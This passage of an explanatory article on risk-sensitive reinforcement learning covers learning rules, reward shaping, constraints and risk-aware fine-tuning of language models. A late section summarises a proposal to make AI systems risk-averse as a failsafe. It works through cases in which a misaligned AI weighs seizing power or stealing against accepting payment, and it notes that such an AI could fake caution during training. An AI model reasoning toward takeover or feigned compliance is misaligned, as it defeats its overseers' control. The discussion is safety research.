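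A habit of repeating choices can bias a model's estimates in the other direction. Someone who stays with a machine out of habit after a loss looks as if they learned little from it, so a model that leaves out the habit will tend to underestimate how fast they learn from bad surprises.

Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, propose that a good surprise directly increases people's willingness to take a risk on their next choice, and a bad surprise reduces it. People behaved this way in an experiment that varied the value and risk of the options independently. This effect could change how much risk people take even if the values they learn are risk-neutral.

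### From a learning rule to an objective

Even if people do use the κ rule, it is easy to misstate what the rule optimizes. Mahajan and Seymour list it among methods that maximize the expected return minus a multiple of some risk measure of the return. Applying the earlier formula for the learned value at every step of a fixed policy gives

V(s) = E(return) − κ E(|δ₀| + γ|δ₁| + γ²|δ₂| + ⋯)

where δ₀, δ₁ and so on are the TD errors that remain after learning. The rule does subtract a penalty from the expected return, but this penalty depends on how the outcome unfolds as well as on the distribution of the return. In the earlier example of a 1/4 chance of 10 at κ = 0.5, the average total surprise is 3 with a single draw but 3.75 with two coin flips, which is why the two-flip version has a lower value.

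An experiment could test this difference by having people learn from experience about two options with the same distribution of payoffs, one that reveals its result at once and one that reveals it in two stages. The κ rule predicts that risk-averse people will come to prefer the one-stage option, while people who care only about the risk of the total should be indifferent. Neither the slot machines nor the investment game included such a pair.

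## How should a designer specify a risk-averse agent?

The designer of a cautious agent has to decide what it should be cautious about before choosing a learning rule. The rules discussed so far differ in which outcomes they group together, which sources of randomness they count and how they respond to changes in the rewards.

### One run or many?

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies of the agent from the running example, each choosing between a sure 4 and a gamble between 9 and 0. If the outcomes are independent, the gambles total about 45,000 with a standard deviation of 450, so the total practically never falls below the 40,000 from always taking the sure 4. With κ above 1/9, a κ-learner still takes the sure 4 in every copy, so the operator gets about 5,000 less.

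If a single hidden flaw decides the outcome for every copy, the total is either 90,000 or 0, and caution may be justified. Copies of the same software often do fail together. The designer has to find out whether they do from something other than the TD error, which compares one copy's target with one estimate and is the same whether or not failures are shared.

Within a single run, a designer must choose between nested and whole-return risk. Whole-return risk is easier to interpret, but Moghimi and Ku note that it leaves unclear how the agent will treat risk later in the run. Their method therefore uses the learned return distributions to compute the risk measure that the original plan implies in each later state. A designer can check these measures before deployment for states in which the plan has become reckless.

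### Chance and ignorance

A gamble can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because nobody knows the odds. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses a separate risk measure for each kind of uncertainty. An inner measure covers random outcomes, and an outer measure covers the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities. The agent updates these beliefs from data.

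In the running example, suppose the chance of winning is either 30% or 70%, and the agent considers both equally likely. The outer measure is either the mean or CVaR at α = 0.5, which here keeps only the less favourable possibility:

| Inner measure (outcomes) | Outer measure (beliefs) | Value before any data | Value once the agent knows the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 4.5 | 6.3 |
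| Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Expectile, κ = 0.5 | Mean | 2.53 | 3.94 |
| Expectile, κ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.13 | 3.94 |

The agent in the second row refuses the gamble at first and accepts it after learning the odds, while the agents with an expectile keep preferring the sure 4. A designer worried about the agent's ignorance probably wants the agent in the second row, but a κ-learner's caution is permanent. The designer sets its initial estimate, and κ does not depend on how much data the agent has seen.

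The outer measure also has a compounding problem, because Han and colleagues apply it afresh at every step. Suppose an agent uses two machines in turn, a working one that pays 10 and a broken one that pays 0. The total is certain to be 10, but the agent doesn't know which machine is broken. An outer CVaR at α = 0.5 counts only the worst case for each machine separately, so it values the sequence at 0.

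### Hazards that never appear in the data

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* argues that risk sensitivity is necessary in deployment because of dangers such as wrong assumptions, lack of data and misspecification. It interprets the size of β as the degree of distrust in the assumed distribution. The worst-case interpretations of expectiles and entropic risk support part of this claim, since both describe an adversary who changes the probabilities of known outcomes.

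Risk-sensitive TD methods give no protection against an outcome that never occurred in training. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster and the agent tries it 100 times, there is a 37% chance that it never sees the disaster. If the action otherwise always gives the same result, its TD errors shrink to zero and the agent treats it as safe, whatever the value of κ or θ. Meanwhile, the agent lowers its estimate of a harmless action with noisy rewards. A mistake in the reward function can also go unnoticed. If the designer accidentally gives a reliable reward for something harmful, the reward doesn't vary, so the agent makes no deduction for risk.

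Even when the possible outcomes are known, a single parameter can't express distrust of some probabilities and not others. Suppose a simulator gives a hazard a probability of 1%, but the designer thinks it could be 5%. To cover this, κ must be about 0.68, which multiplies the hazard's odds by 5.2. The same κ makes the agent treat a well-tested fair coin as if it had only a 16% chance of landing favorably. Domain randomization is more selective when applied only to the doubtful parts of the simulator, because it turns the designer's uncertainty about those parts into variation in the outcomes the agent experiences.

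### Which changes to the reward are harmless?

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, the designer gives each state a number Φ(s) (zero for end states) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding these terms leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

It is also harmless for error transforms. Lower every estimate V(s) by Φ(s), and the new TD error is

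r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the old TD error, so any function of it is also unchanged. The fixed point shifts by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the rule has several fixed points, as a sigmoid or clipped rule can, the starting estimates need to shift too. Otherwise, shaping can affect which fixed point the rule reaches.

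Over a whole run, the added rewards cancel except for −Φ at the start. This shifts the CVaR and entropic risk of the whole return by a constant, so it doesn't change any decision.

Target transforms lack this protection because their effect depends on the level of the target. Under the squashing function h with a squared error, the gamble in the running example is worth 3.38, so the agent takes the safe action, which is worth 4. Setting Φ to −100 in the start state and 0 elsewhere adds 100 to the reward for either action. The gamble is then worth about 104.46 and the safe action 104, so the agent gambles.

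Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the agent's choices under the κ rule, because expectiles scale by the same constant, or under pure power transforms. With the exponential transform, the designer must also divide θ by that constant. In the running example, the agent chooses the sure reward at θ = 0.1. If the designer divides the rewards by ten but keeps θ the same, the agent gambles, because the gamble is worth 0.44 and the sure reward is worth 0.4.

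Rescaling the rewards without changing θ can remove the agent's caution. In the safe-or-risky example of Thoppe and colleagues, dividing all the rewards by 100 makes the cautious agent take the risk at every step. Training code that divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread therefore changes the agent's attitude to risk while it learns.

| Change to the rewards | κ rule | Exponential error transform | TD error clipped at ±1 | Values squashed by h |
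|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | harmless | harmless | harmless if the fixed point is unique | can change the policy |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | harmless | harmless if θ is adjusted | can change the policy | can change the policy |

### Can the reward express the caution itself?

A designer usually can't make an agent risk-averse by changing only the reward and keeping an ordinary learning algorithm, though that would be simpler. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They show that if γ is at least 0.5 and two such rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no reward of this kind has a return equal to the logarithm, square root or exponential utility of the original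 return. Under a concave utility, an extra unit of reward adds less after good luck, but a reward of this kind can't depend on what happened before.

The theorem still leaves two ways to specify a risk-averse agent with a reward. First, for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal, but the designer would need to know the policy already. Second, the theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that cannot occur in the environment. If each state can be reached by only one path, the state reveals the whole history, and a reward can express any utility of the return. Augmented states use the same idea by storing the part of the history that matters.

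A constraint is often closer to what the designer means. In the running example, suppose the agent should maximize its mean return while ending up with nothing at most 10% of the time. The best policy gambles with probability 0.2 and has a mean return of 4.1. A penalty can't single out this policy. The agent always gambles if the penalty for ending up with nothing is below 1, and never gambles if it is above 1. At exactly 1, all mixtures are equally good. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward reproduces the ranking of policies under such a constraint.

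The designer still has to choose what to constrain. A limit of 0.1 on average harm allows a harm of 100 once in a thousand runs. Limiting the probability of serious harm, or the CVaR of harm, avoids this.

Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as remaining able to return to the start. An instruction of this kind could also tell the agent to avoid states from which it could easily reach danger, as well as the dangerous states themselves. This may help when a simulator understates a risk. But an ordinary reward can express such an instruction only for one known environment at a time.

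### Training language models

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the state is usually the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The state and action together determine the next state, and the reward often comes once, for the complete response.

Much of the mismatch between nested and whole-return risk disappears when the agent is a language model generating text. The state already contains the full history, so the agent doesn't need to keep a separate record of it. If the reward for a given text is fixed, the environment adds no randomness after the prompt, and a κ-learner that stores action values would learn the ordinary optimal values for any κ between −1 and 1. The remaining randomness comes from the model's own choice of tokens, and recent methods apply their risk measures to that.

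*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies exponential utility once to the reward for each response, with a risk-seeking parameter to encourage exploration. Ordinary training tends to concentrate on solutions the model is already likely to produce, so it may never find better ones. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the entropic value for a single prompt rises with accuracy, so the transform preserves the ranking of policies on that prompt. Across prompts, it gives more weight to gains on hard ones. With θ = −4, raising accuracy from 0 to 10% on a hard prompt adds 0.46 to the entropic value, while raising it from 90% to 100% on an easy one adds 0.03.

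In tests of five models on six mathematics benchmarks, the method improved the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) aim to prevent rare harmful responses. They point out that limits on average harm let very safe responses offset harmful ones, so they maximize CVaR instead. They train a single model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose how cautious it is in each application. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each level of caution.

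Their objective has a surprising property. They apply CVaR to the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model:

reward − c × log(model's probability of the response / reference model's probability)

Suppose a prompt has a good response with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, the reference model gives the bad one 10% of the time, and c = 0.5. The policy with the highest mean score after the penalty gives the bad response 1.5% of the time. The penalty lowers the good response's score from 1 to 0.955. It raises the bad response's score from 0 to 0.955, because the policy gives that response less often than the reference model does.

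Both responses have the same score, so CVaR equals the mean at every α. No other policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the mean. The same calculation works for any set of rewards, so α would make no difference if the network could represent every policy and training found the best one. Differences between risk levels in practice must come from the limits of the network or of training. Applying CVaR to the reward alone, and subtracting the average penalty separately, would make the best policy depend on α. In the example, the best policy at α = 0.05 would then almost never give the bad response.

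Liu and colleagues also compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. If one prompt in ten always gets a terrible response, those responses are the worst 10% of what users see, but they have only a tenth of the weight in the objective.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies nested CVaR and entropic risk token by token. The random quantity in its loss is the log ratio between the reference model's probability for a token and the trained model's. The method therefore guards against drift from the reference model, which is a different danger from harmful responses. In tests on film reviews and assistant dialogues, it generally reduced this drift and predicted human preferences about as well as earlier methods or better.

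These simplifications no longer hold when a model works as an agent. Tools, websites and users respond unpredictably, and rewards may arrive at several points, so nested risk again differs from the risk of the whole return.

### Risk aversion as a failsafe

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes making AI systems risk-averse about the money and computing power they control, to limit the damage if an AI turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Even with such goals, a risk-averse AI might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a risky attempt to seize power.

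The proposal recommends exponential utility, 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose the AI believes that a takeover has a 50% chance of success and that its developers have a 51% chance of paying as promised. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. With exponential utility, the AI's choices don't depend on its existing wealth, so trainers can judge them without knowing how much it owns.

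More risk aversion is not always safer. If the same AI, with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.01, could instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, it would still cooperate for the $394. If its parameter were above about 0.07, it would steal.

Developers can train risk aversion only with small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it carries over to astronomically high stakes. Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time. Training on low-stakes choices raised that rate to between 52% and about 70%, depending on the method, while adjusting the model's internal activity instead raised it to 39%. These are large effects, but even with the best method the model failed to choose the safe option about 30% of the time, which is too often for a reliable failsafe.

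A designer can also learn little about an agent's attitude to large gambles from its choices on small ones. Forethought describes an AI with a parameter of 0.000001, which values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000, almost the mean. In the takeover example, the same AI would cooperate for about $3.9 million. At low stakes, its choices are nearly indistinguishable from those of a risk-neutral AI that would not cooperate for any affordable payment.

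Critics object that an AI that wants power could fake caution during training. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a simple trait that training may instil before an AI learns to deceive, but accepts that an ambitious and deceptive AI would defeat the method. Critics also argue that payment buys only work that people can evaluate, which is a problem for safety research. Forethought suggests audits and delaying payment until developers can judge the work.

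A deeper objection is that taking over may be the cautious choice. An AI that is almost certain to succeed takes little risk by trying, and Forethought agrees that small payments wouldn't stop it. An AI that cares about the distant future may also see leaving humans in control as the riskier option. Forethought argues that slightly higher payments would outweigh this motive. The disagreement is partly about which quantity the AI is risk-averse about. Forethought warns against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximizing welfare, because such an AI might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the chance of catastrophe.

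### Testing the objective in small environments

A designer can check many of these choices before training on the real task:

1. Write the intended objective as a formula, and state the unit of reward. For exponential utility, give θ in terms of that unit.
2. Build a few environments small enough to solve exactly, and calculate the best policy under the formula.
3. Make sure that competing objectives disagree in them. For example, offer a choice between a sure amount and four fair gambles between 0 and 10, without discounting. At κ = 0.5, an agent that maximizes the nested expectile should switch to the sure amount at 10, and one that maximizes the expectile of the whole return at 15.4. A risk-neutral agent should switch at 20. Another environment should include a later decision, where greedy distributional agents go wrong.
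4. Train the agent with the code intended for the real task, including any clipping and normalization. Repeat this with different starting estimates, rescaled rewards and a shaping term.
5. Score the learned policy with the formula and compare it with the best policy. If it falls short, repeat the test with a table of values. A shortfall that remains after thorough training points to the learning rule, and one that disappears points to the neural network.

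Another environment should contain a hazard that never occurs during training. None of these learning rules can detect such a hazard, so the designer must either restrict where the agent may go or widen the training conditions until the hazard appears.
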